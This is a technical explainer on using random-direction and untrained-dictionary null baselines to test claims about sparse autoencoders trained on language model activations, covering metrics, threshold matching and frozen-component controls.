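# Random-direction and untrained-dictionary controls for sparse autoencoder claims

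## What sparse autoencoders claim and why the claims need a random control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs became a standard tool of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, after early work on small language models found parts that respond to DNA sequences or legal terminology. The claim attached to such results is that the parts correspond to things the language model itself represents, and that training the SAE is what found them. Nobody has a correct list of parts for a real language model to check against, so researchers rely on indirect scores, which are hard to interpret without a comparison in which some or all of the system is random.

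### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, which every layer then updates. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector. Much of the work on random controls uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activation vectors each hold 2,304 numbers, so each vector is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

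The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a feature (a property of the input, such as being written in French) as a direction in the activation space. On this account, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

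In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

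Overlapping feature directions cause interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ gives the right answer unless both features are on at once, when they cancel. If each is on with probability p, that happens with probability p², which is negligible for rare features. A linear readout with no cut-off at zero never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. The scheme therefore depends on sparse features, which the design of an SAE assumes, and on a threshold in the readout, which the SAE supplies.

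### The autoencoder

If superposition is right, an activation vector x is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a very long list. An SAE is an attempt to learn that list, together with a rule for which entries apply to a given x:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The sparse code z is a list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each entry is a latent. Row j of W_enc is the encoder vector of latent j. Its dot product with x, plus a bias, gives a pre-activation, which the function σ sets to zero unless it is large enough. When the result is above zero, the latent fires and adds its decoder direction d_j, which is column j of W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂. The decoder directions form the dictionary. The encoder vector controls when the latent fires, and the decoder direction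 is what it adds to the reconstruction. These are separate parameters, so an experimenter can randomise one and train the other.

In the original recipe, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The decoder directions stay at a fixed length throughout, since otherwise training could lower the penalty for nothing by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. The common variants differ in σ and in how they enforce sparsity:

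- A ReLU SAE uses σ(t) = max(0, t) and leaves sparsity to the penalty, which also biases the surviving values downwards.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE makes that selection over a whole batch, so the average is k but one input may use more latents than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold θ, passes t through unchanged above θ and outputs zero below it; its penalty falls on the number of active latents instead of their size.

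The expansion factor is m/n, the number of latents per dimension of the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a factor of 32, which gives 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, commonly between 20 and 200. A dead latent is one that practically never fires, and Korznikov and colleagues set the threshold at one firing per million tokens. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the latents in very wide dictionaries can be dead without countermeasures. These quantities all matter for a fair control, because a dictionary full of dead latents is in effect a smaller dictionary, and many evaluation scores change with L0 regardless of how good the directions are.

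The training loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the latents are meaningful. In *SAEBench*, the benchmark suite from which most SAE scores now come, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by storing an entry for every activation, yet give no insight into the model. Because sparsity and reconstruction are only proxies for that insight, the field has added other measurements.

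### The four scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. A related metric, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x. It is 1 if the model predicts as well as it does with x, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does with the activation set to zero.

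To produce an automated interpretability score, a language model first reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A language model given only the description then predicts which of a set of new texts activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 texts that activate it and 50 that don't, and report the accuracy, so guessing scores 0.50. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a version called fuzzing, in which the language model judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the latent. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a true example ranks above a false one, so chance is again 0.5.

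In sparse probing, the experimenter takes labelled examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the groups using only those k latents. With k = 1, this tests whether a single latent represents the concept. Chance accuracy is 0.50 when the two groups are the same size.

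Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's output. The usual test is RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues explain with Paris and Tokyo. The experimenter encodes both city names with the SAE, learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the mean of a cause score (whether the target attribute changed) and an isolation score (whether the other attributes stayed the same).

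The causal-editing score has no fixed chance level, and a useless SAE can score well above zero. One SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B collapsed completely, explaining 0.000 of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. This is probably because RAVEL averages a cause score and an isolation score, and an edit that does nothing fails on cause and passes on isolation. The 0.485 comes from one layer of one model, so anyone using the score has to measure what a useless SAE gets in their own setup.

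| Score | Value with nothing learned | A fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | no fixed value; 0.485 in one collapsed SAE | 0.72 |

The right-hand column gives Korznikov and colleagues' results for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These values are ordinary for an SAE. In Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a publicly released JumpReLU SAE on the same layer scored 0.839 for automated interpretability, 0.722 for one-latent probing and 0.706 for RAVEL.

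### What a null baseline tests

All of these trained values sit well above the middle column, and it is tempting to conclude that training found the model's features. The conclusion needs one more step. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale of six levels:

1. The activation contains information about the feature.
2. A decoder of a stated kind can read the feature's value.
3. A method has recovered the feature's direction itself.
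4. The reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route.
6. The whole account predicts cases to which nobody fitted it.

The claim that training found the model's directions is at level 3. Probing gives evidence about level 2, loss recovered about level 4, and causal editing about level 5. A good description of a latent does not show that the model uses the latent. None of these four scores measures level 3, so inferring from high scores that training found the model's directions assumes that only the right directions could score so well.

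A null baseline tests that assumption. It repeats the experiment without the component being credited, for example by using random directions while keeping the network, data, dictionary size, L0 and scoring procedure the same. A high score supports the claim that training found meaningful directions only if the score falls when the directions don't come from training. The strength of this evidence is the probability of a high score if the directions are meaningful, divided by its probability if they are not. A paper that reports only the trained SAE provides no estimate of the second probability.

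The chance values in the table cannot replace a random control. A judge that guesses gets an interpretability score of 0.50, but there is no reason to expect a random latent to score that low. Although its encoder vector is random, the activations come from a trained network, where similar texts tend to lie close together, so texts far out along a random direction may well have something in common. And when a probing test picks the best of 73,728 latents for a concept, some latent will fit by luck, as Korznikov and colleagues note.

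If the trained SAE and the baseline score the same, the score does not distinguish learned directions from random ones. This does not show that the trained SAE learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A clear gap in the trained SAE's favor is evidence for the learned directions, but its strength depends on what else differed. If the baseline also lacked a learned encoder, the gap may arise because the trained SAE's features fire at better-chosen times, in which case it is only weak evidence about the directions.

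The method has a precedent in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the test's outcome depends on the data distribution, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version.

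### Three questions for a control

"Compared with random" can mean several things, and papers on SAEs do not all mean the same one.

To test whether training the dictionary matters, an experimenter keeps the trained language model and randomises all or part of the SAE. Chanin, working with synthetic activations, includes three such controls: an SAE with random weights, another with random weights and a threshold tuned to restore the original L0, and a third with shuffled decoder directions, so that each latent fires exactly when it did before but writes another latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues freeze one component at random values and train the rest, and their baselines come close to fully trained SAEs on several of the scores.

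To test whether the language model's training matters, researchers can fully train an SAE on a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models, and in many settings the SAEs scored about as well on automated interpretability as those trained on the real models. This control can give a different answer from the untrained-dictionary control. An SAE trained on a random network may easily beat an untrained dictionary, because text has sparse structure of its own and a random network can pass that structure on. The SAE would then have found real structure from the text, but nothing that the language model had learned.

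A claim that one latent controls how politely a model answers is about a single direction, so averaging results over a dictionary can't test it. A dictionary may contain latents that no random direction matches even if it does no better than random on average, and it may contain many useless latents even if its average is better than random. An appropriate test compares the latent with many random directions, applied at the same layer and strength, or with other latents that fire about as often.

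Suppose an SAE paper reports a latent with the automatic description "dates" and an interpretability score of 0.87. The description is informative, because the judge got 87 of 100 test texts right when half of them activated the latent and guessing would have given about 50. But the score doesn't show that training had to find a "dates" direction. Dates are common and easy to spot, so a latent with random parts could activate on them by chance. Korznikov and colleagues show a latent from one of their partly random SAEs with the description "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". If random latents in the same network average 0.55 and rarely pass 0.70, then 0.87 is good evidence that training did something for this latent, but if they average 0.86, a typical random latent would score about as well. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for SAEs with random components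 and 0.90 for fully trained ones, but the rest of each partly random SAE had still learned from data, so this comparison does not give the score of a wholly random latent.

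## Generating random directions and wholly untrained dictionaries

To find out what a wholly random latent scores, an experimenter has to build one whose encoder vector and decoder direction both come from a random number generator. Drawing the vectors takes a line of code. Most of the work lies in matching the result to the trained SAE, because a random dictionary that fires more often, or pushes the model harder, can score differently for that reason alone. The steps, in order, are:

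1. Draw as many encoder vectors and decoder directions as the trained SAE has latents, from a stated distribution.
2. Scale each one to unit length, or to the length of the trained vector it replaces.
3. Set the firing thresholds on a sample of real activations so that L0 agrees with the trained SAE's, and check the firing rates of individual latents as well as the average.
4. If the test edits activations, give each random edit the same size as the trained one.
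5. Apply the same dead-latent rule to both dictionaries and report how many latents it removes from each.
6. Score both on the same texts with the same settings, and repeat with several random draws.

The experimenter also has to decide whether a latent's decoder direction copies its encoder vector. If it does, every active latent moves the reconstruction at least partly towards the activation that triggered it. If the two are drawn separately, the latent adds a direction unrelated to what made it fire, and the reconstruction is noise. Both versions are untrained, but they can score differently on reconstruction and editing, so a paper should state which one it used.

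### Where the directions come from

Researchers have used four sources of control directions, and each rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Source of the directions | What it keeps from the trained system | What a trained SAE rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | Width and vector length | Any direction would do |
| Covariance-matched random vectors | Also the directions in which activations vary most | Any high-variance direction would do |
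| The trained decoder, shuffled | The encoder, every firing, and the full set of learned directions | Well-timed firing is enough, whatever the latent writes |
| Other live latents of the same SAE | A learned direction | Any direction this SAE learned would do |

An isotropic direction in an n-dimensional activation space is a vector of n independent standard normal draws, divided by its length. It is a weak control because activations vary more along some directions than others. The variance along a unit vector r is rᵀCr, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. For an isotropic r, this averages to the total variance divided by n. In a hypothetical space with 2,304 dimensions, suppose ten principal directions share half of the variance equally and the other 2,294 share the rest. Each of the ten holds 5% of the variance, while an isotropic direction captures about 0.04% on average.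 A latent along one of the ten would beat nearly every isotropic control on any score that depends on variance, even if the direction meant nothing.

Covariance-matched directions remove most of that advantage. Korznikov and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of web text, sampled vectors from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, and normalised them. Summing centred activations with random Gaussian weights gives the same distribution and avoids factorising a large matrix. In the invented example, such a direction captures about 2.5% of the variance, nearly 60 times as much as an isotropic one. The Gaussian matches only the covariance, so it lacks the clusters and long tails that sparse features should leave in the activations.

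Covariance matching can give a weaker baseline than isotropic sampling. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder of a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and trained the rest, covariance-matched directions explained 0.57 of the variance and isotropic ones 0.43. When they froze the encoder instead, covariance-matched directions explained only 0.11 and isotropic ones 0.48. At layer 19, the frozen-encoder gap was much smaller, with 0.52 for covariance-matched directions and 0.56 for isotropic ones. A likely reason for the reversal is that covariance-matched encoder vectors overlap heavily, so many latents fire on the same tokens and carry redundant information. An untrained dictionary has no trained component to compensate for poorly sampled directions, so it makes sense to run both samplers and compare the trained SAE with the better one.

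Shuffling the trained decoder is a more targeted control because it breaks only the pairing between firings and directions. It is useless for any score computed from the code alone, since the code does not change. Chanin found, as expected, that probing and automated interpretability scores stayed within noise of the intact SAE's. Shuffling can push explained variance below a null of zero, because writing the wrong directions adds reconstruction error.

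A claim about one latent calls for the last source in the table. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, fine-tuned three language models on synthetic medical notes that end with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then looked for SAE latents whose suppression makes a model less likely to reproduce those details. With h the activation at a token, z the latent's value there and d its decoder direction, the edit and its isotropic control are

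$$h' = h + \alpha\, z\, d \qquad\qquad h'_{\text{control}} = h + \alpha\, \lVert z\,d \rVert\, r$$

with α = −2 and r a random unit vector. The control acts at the same tokens as the real edit and moves the activation equally far at each one. Lee and colleagues also kept r fixed across all tokens in a pass through the model. With a fresh r at every token the pushes could partly cancel, whereas the learned direction is the same each time, and the control would be too easy to beat.

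Isotropic directions matched in size were still too weak a control. In layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the selected latent lowered the average log-probability of the patient's name by 4.57, against 1.97 for isotropic directions. Lee and colleagues then replaced r with the decoder directions of 20 other live latents from the same SAE, at the same tokens and sizes, and 14 of the 20 lowered the log-probability more than the selected latent did. Most of the apparent effect came from using a direction from this dictionary, rather than from the specific latent selected. A latent can pass this stricter control. In layer 16 of the same model, the selected latent lowered the log-probability by 1.06, and none of the 20 others had a comparable effect.

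Lee and colleagues introduced this control because they had the opposite worry. An isotropic vector is nearly perpendicular to the region where real activations lie, so adding it might disrupt the model more than adding a learned direction does, for reasons unrelated to private data. An isotropic control can therefore be too weak or too strong, and it is hard to know which in advance.

With N control directions, the smallest p-value a rank test can give is 1/(N + 1), so beating all 20 gives 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls. The trained latent and the controls must also be selected in the same way. In this experiment, the latent was chosen as the best of a set of candidates on separate texts, while the 20 controls were picked at random. This favors the trained latent, so its loss in layer 8 is more informative, but a narrow win under the same conditions would be weak evidence. A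 fairer test would choose the best random direction by the same procedure and compare it with the trained latent.

### How close a random direction comes to a given feature

Anyone who matches latents to known features by picking the best match from a large set needs to know how closely the best of m random directions would align with a given feature's direction by chance.

The cosine of two independent isotropic unit vectors averages zero. Its square averages 1/n, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and no coordinate is favoured. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√n, or 0.021 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. In high dimensions the cosine is close to normally distributed, so the chance that one vector exceeds a cosine of t falls roughly as exp(−nt²/2). Setting m times that chance equal to 1 gives a first estimate of the best match:

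$$t_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

This is slightly too high, because the tail of a normal distribution is thinner than the bare exponential. The standard correction is

$$t_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left[\sqrt{2\ln m} - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln m}}\right]$$

For the 73,728 latents that Korznikov and colleagues use on Gemma-2-2B, the first formula gives 0.099 and the corrected one gives 0.088. A random dictionary of that size has no latent that points even loosely towards a given feature. In their synthetic test, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the two formulas give 0.40 and 0.34.

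The same cosine can thus be likely or very unlikely by chance, depending on the dimension. A best match of 0.3 is slightly below what chance would produce in the synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B it is more than 14 standard deviations from zero. The width of the dictionary, m, matters far less than the dimension because it enters only through the square root of its logarithm. Doubling the dictionary on Gemma-2-2B raises the best random match by only about 0.003. When only the highest-scoring pair is reported, the chance baseline has to account for all the pairs. The synthetic test has 3,200 true features and 3,200 latents, which make about 10 million pairs, and the best of those would reach a cosine of about 0.5 by chance.

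Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered when its cosine similarity with some latent exceeds 0.8. A random direction is very unlikely to reach this threshold by chance in either setting. For Gemma-2-2B, they calculate that the probability of any of 73,728 isotropic random directions coming that close to a given feature is at most 4.67 × 10⁻³¹⁶. The same bound for the synthetic test is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per feature.

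None of these figures carries over to covariance-matched directions, which crowd into the part of the space where the activations vary. The typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√n_eff, where

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

is the effective number of dimensions. It equals n when all the variances are equal and shrinks as a few of them take over. In the invented case above it is about 40, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.16 instead of 0.02. The formula for the best match becomes unreliable there too, because a few large components dominate the cosine and its distribution is no longer close to normal. It is safer to draw the whole random dictionary, match it to the features in the same way as the trained one, and use the result as the null.

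### Thresholds and firing rates

Random directions become an untrained dictionary once each latent has a firing threshold. The simplest method is to use the same threshold for every latent and adjust it until L0 matches the trained SAE's. Chanin did this for a 16,384-latent SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 20,000 tokens, and reached an L0 of 124.5, compared with 124.7 for the trained SAE.

A random encoder can have nearly the same average number of active latents as a trained one and still be a poor match for it. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE codes to pair equivalent items from different formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof assistants. As a control, they replaced the encoder of a 131,072-latent SAE on Gemma-2-9B with random unit vectors, without biases, and tuned one global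 threshold. The random encoder averaged 122.6 active latents per token, close to the trained encoder's 127.8, but its median was 50, and 11% of its latents, about 14,000, never fired on the calibration sample.

Yang and colleagues put this down to a single threshold on anisotropic activations, meaning activations that favour some directions over others. Some arithmetic shows how it can happen. On a token with activation x, the pre-activations of isotropic encoder vectors spread out like a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖x‖/√n. The expected number above a threshold θ is

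$$m \cdot P\!\left(Z > \frac{\theta\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. The count depends on the token only through the length of its activation, and it does so very steeply, because the threshold sits far out in the tail. If a token of median length activates 50 of the 131,072 latents, one that is 20% longer activates about 330, and one that is 50% longer about 1,600. A minority of long activations is enough to pull the mean far above the median.

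The silent latents are probably caused instead by a large common component that activations in language models tend to share. Without a bias to cancel this component, a latent whose encoder vector points away from it starts below zero on almost every token and seldom reaches the threshold, while one that points along it fires all the time.

The trained SAE beat the random encoder in 16 of 17 matching comparisons, but some of that margin may come from these mismatches, because the random encoder's codes were much sparser than intended on most tokens and its dictionary was missing 11% of its latents. The wider margins are probably too large for the mismatches to explain fully, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of training.

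Per-latent thresholds solve the problem of unequal firing rates. For each random latent, choose a target rate p and set the threshold at the value that its pre-activation exceeds on a fraction p of the calibration tokens. The targets can come from the trained SAE, by giving each random latent the firing rate of a different trained latent. The rates then add up to the trained L0, the two dictionaries have the same mix of common and rare latents, and no latent is silent unless its trained partner is. This is the better default, though it has costs:

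- It fits one number per latent to the data. These thresholds absorb the mean and the spread of the activations along each direction, so the dictionary is slightly less untrained than before.
- It needs far more data than tuning a single number. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 firings, which means a million tokens for a latent that fires once in 10,000. In a sample of 20,000 tokens such a latent would fire about twice.
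- It leaves the count per token free. Long activations will still switch on more latents than short ones. Scaling every activation to the same length before the random encoder, or keeping the top k latents on each token, evens this out, but a trained JumpReLU SAE also uses more latents on some tokens than on others, so exact equality may overshoot.

Chanin chose a single threshold, reasoning that a random encoder has no learned feature structure for per-latent thresholds to exploit. The trained SAE in that comparison has learned thresholds from 2.59 to 16.76, with a mean of 3.13. The argument is sound about features, and a single threshold keeps the control closer to fully untrained. But it overlooks that thresholds also correct for offsets and unequal variances, and a random encoder needs that correction as much as a trained one. A single threshold is easy to add, so it is sensible to report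 both versions, along with the median number of active latents and the share of latents that never fire.

The dead-latent rule also needs enough data. A latent that is silent over 20,000 tokens could still have a true firing rate as high as one in 7,000, far above the one-in-a-million cut-off that Korznikov and colleagues use. By that cut-off, 0.1% of latents were dead in their fully trained SAEs and 1% in SAEs with a random encoder but trained thresholds. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 11% from the matching study because the samples differ, but they suggest that most silent latents in a random encoder result from bad thresholds rather than from the random vectors. Excluding dead latents from scoring stops them from lowering an average, but scores that pick the best latent for a concept still have fewer candidates to choose from.

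### Untrained dictionaries that researchers have scored

Few papers seem to have scored a dictionary without any trained parts. Chanin ran an L0-matched untrained dictionary through six SAEBench tests, three times each, and it scored well below the trained SAE on all six. Both dictionaries need the same evaluation settings. Chanin's tests used a reduced configuration to save computing time, with 200 latents for automated interpretability instead of 1,000. The trained SAE scored 0.790 in this configuration and 0.820 in the full one. Comparing the random dictionary's reduced-configuration score with a published full-configuration score would have overstated the gap by 0.03.

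Yang and colleagues' random encoder is a second case, but their matching task uses only the code, so it doesn't test a random decoder.

A third comes from vision. Korznikov and colleagues took existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. They built random counterparts with the same architecture and Kaiming-initialised weights (random values whose spread depends on layer size). From each SAE they selected latents that fire on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and for each latent they displayed ImageNet pictures at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of its activation. Looking below the maximum is a good precaution, since the top few images can look coherent by chance even when those in the middle of the range have little in common. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer single concepts than the random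 ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and they concluded that the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

This is suggestive at most. The comparison has no numerical score or blind rating, and the description mentions no adjustment of thresholds to equalise L0. The filter for rare latents may also affect the two kinds of SAE differently. If these SAEs use a plain ReLU and start from zero biases, a random latent fires on about half of all inputs on average. Those that fire on fewer than 0.1% are therefore an unusual minority, probably the ones whose encoder vectors point away from nearly all the activations, whereas training for sparsity is meant to produce rare latents. The same display would be a much stronger test if thresholds were set to equalise the firing rates and raters did not know which SAE each set of pictures came from.

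## Training with frozen random parts

Chanin's untrained dictionary did worse than the trained SAE on every test, but neither its encoder nor its decoder was trained, so the gap does not show which of the two mattered. Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026) freeze either the decoder directions or the encoder vectors at random values, train everything else as usual, and compare the result with a fully trained SAE. In a third control, they let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their initial values.

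### Models, data and starting values

The SAEs read the residual stream, the running activation vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Korznikov and colleagues repeat some of these experiments on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, to see whether the results carry over. With an expansion factor of 32, the Llama SAEs have 131,072 latents.

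Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The controls used the same data order and hyperparameters as the full SAE. The results focus on BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. These sweeps use one random seed, and only the comparisons at an L0 of 160 use three. One run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so training a full SAE and all three controls at one sparsity level with one seed takes about two GPU-days.

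The controls for a BatchTopK SAE match its L0 by construction. In a ReLU SAE, freezing half of the SAE can change L0 even when the penalty stays the same, so anyone who runs these controls on one should measure L0 after training and adjust the penalty if L0 no longer matches.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder with both isotropic and covariance-matched starting values. For the main comparisons, they used whichever start did better, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the frozen encoder. The soft-frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE started from isotropic directions. Real activations shape a covariance-matched decoder, so it is not purely random. It also doesn't always perform better. The SAE on Llama-3-8B that collapsed completely was a JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder.

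### One training step

An ordinary SAE also starts from random directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical recipe: it draws decoder directions from a Gaussian, scales each to unit length, and initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Training then updates the two separately and rescales the decoder after every update. Each latent therefore starts out firing on activations that point along its own decoder direction, but training makes its encoder and decoder vectors less aligned. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, the median cosine between the two was about 0.5.

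Let r = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, and w_j the encoder vector of latent j. When the latent is active, the squared reconstruction error has these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial w_j} = -2\,(d_j\cdot r)\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,r$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the encoder vector turns towards x if adding more of d_j would have reduced the error, and away from x if adding more would have increased it. The decoder direction d_j turns towards the part of x missing from the reconstruction. Some recipes, including that of *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), first remove the part of the decoder gradient parallel to d_j, since it changes only the length of d_j, which the rescaling resets anyway.

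The three controls change this step as follows:

- **Frozen decoder.** Compute both gradients, update the encoder vectors and thresholds, and leave every d_j alone. The random direction still appears in the encoder's gradient, so each latent learns to fire when its own random direction would help the reconstruction.
- **Frozen encoder.** Update the thresholds and the decoder directions, and leave every w_j alone. A latent's random encoder vector ranks all possible inputs once and for all, and training can only move the cut-off and choose what the latent writes.
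- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Update everything and rescale the decoder directions to unit length. Then compare each direction d with its stored starting value d⁰, and if their cosine c has fallen below a limit τ, move d back to the edge of the permitted region.

That region is a spherical cap, the set of unit vectors whose cosine with d⁰ is at least τ. Korznikov and colleagues describe the projection in words. The nearest point of the cap is

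$$d \leftarrow \tau\, d^{0} + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;\frac{d - c\,d^{0}}{\lVert d - c\,d^{0}\rVert}$$

Suppose τ is 0.8, as in the main experiments, and an update leaves a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to its starting direction. Its components are then 0.6 along the starting direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it, and the projection changes them to 0.8 and 0.6. The direction still moves the same way from its start, but not as far. The control requires a second copy of the starting decoder, which is about 170 million numbers on Gemma-2-2B.

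| Version | Encoder vectors | Firing thresholds | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained SAE | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Learned | Learned, within a cap around a random start |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Learned | Random |
| Frozen encoder | Random | Learned | Learned |
| Untrained dictionary | Random | Random, or set to match L0 | Random |

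Freezing part of an autoencoder can go wrong in a few ways. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, shrinks weights at every step even when their gradient is zero, so a frozen matrix should be left out of the optimiser. Some training recipes revive dead latents by giving them new directions taken from the data, which would put learned directions into a decoder that is meant to be random. With a frozen encoder, if the decoder directions must also keep unit length, training can't adjust the size of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction, which then depends partly on the arbitrary length of its random encoder vector. A learned scale for each latent would fix this.

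### The lazy-training hypothesis

The two fully frozen controls follow directly from the structure of an SAE, while the soft-frozen decoder is motivated by an observation about how ordinary SAEs train. Korznikov and colleagues tracked a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

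They suggest from this that SAEs may operate in a regime of "lazy training", a term from deep learning theory for a network that fits its data while its weights barely move. For an SAE, this means that reconstruction improves mainly through small adjustments to random vectors, without discovering new directions. Training an SAE whose weights must stay close to their initial values tests this directly. If it does nearly as well as an unconstrained one, large movements were not necessary.

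The snapshots are weaker evidence than the control because they cover only the first tenth of training. Directions that have not moved far after 50 million tokens may still move during the next 450 million. Reconstruction can settle long before directions do. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that computes modulo 113 and measured how well dictionaries from different random seeds agreed. The reconstruction loss had levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a similar pattern in training runs with little compute, where the reconstruction looked converged but the directions agreed hardly better than random ones. On this reading, the early snapshots show an unfinished SAE that finds its directions in the late,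 slow part of training. A histogram of the cosines at the end of training would help to distinguish between the two readings, and it takes almost no work to make.

The soft-frozen SAE doesn't have this weakness, because it trained on all 500 million tokens. With τ = 0.8, a BatchTopK version on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B reached an explained variance of 0.785, against 0.852 for the free SAE. Most of the reconstruction therefore doesn't need directions to move further than the cap allows, but the cap does raise the unexplained variance by about 45%, from 0.148 to 0.215.

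### What the cap rules out

Korznikov and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the soft-frozen decoder with a probability argument. Take a feature whose direction has nothing to do with the random starting values. The chance that it lies inside the cap around one given start is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\tau^2}{2}\right) \approx 10^{-320}$$

for n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, and it stays negligible for the dictionary as a whole. They infer that a soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond chance, and that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments" to the encoder and decoder.

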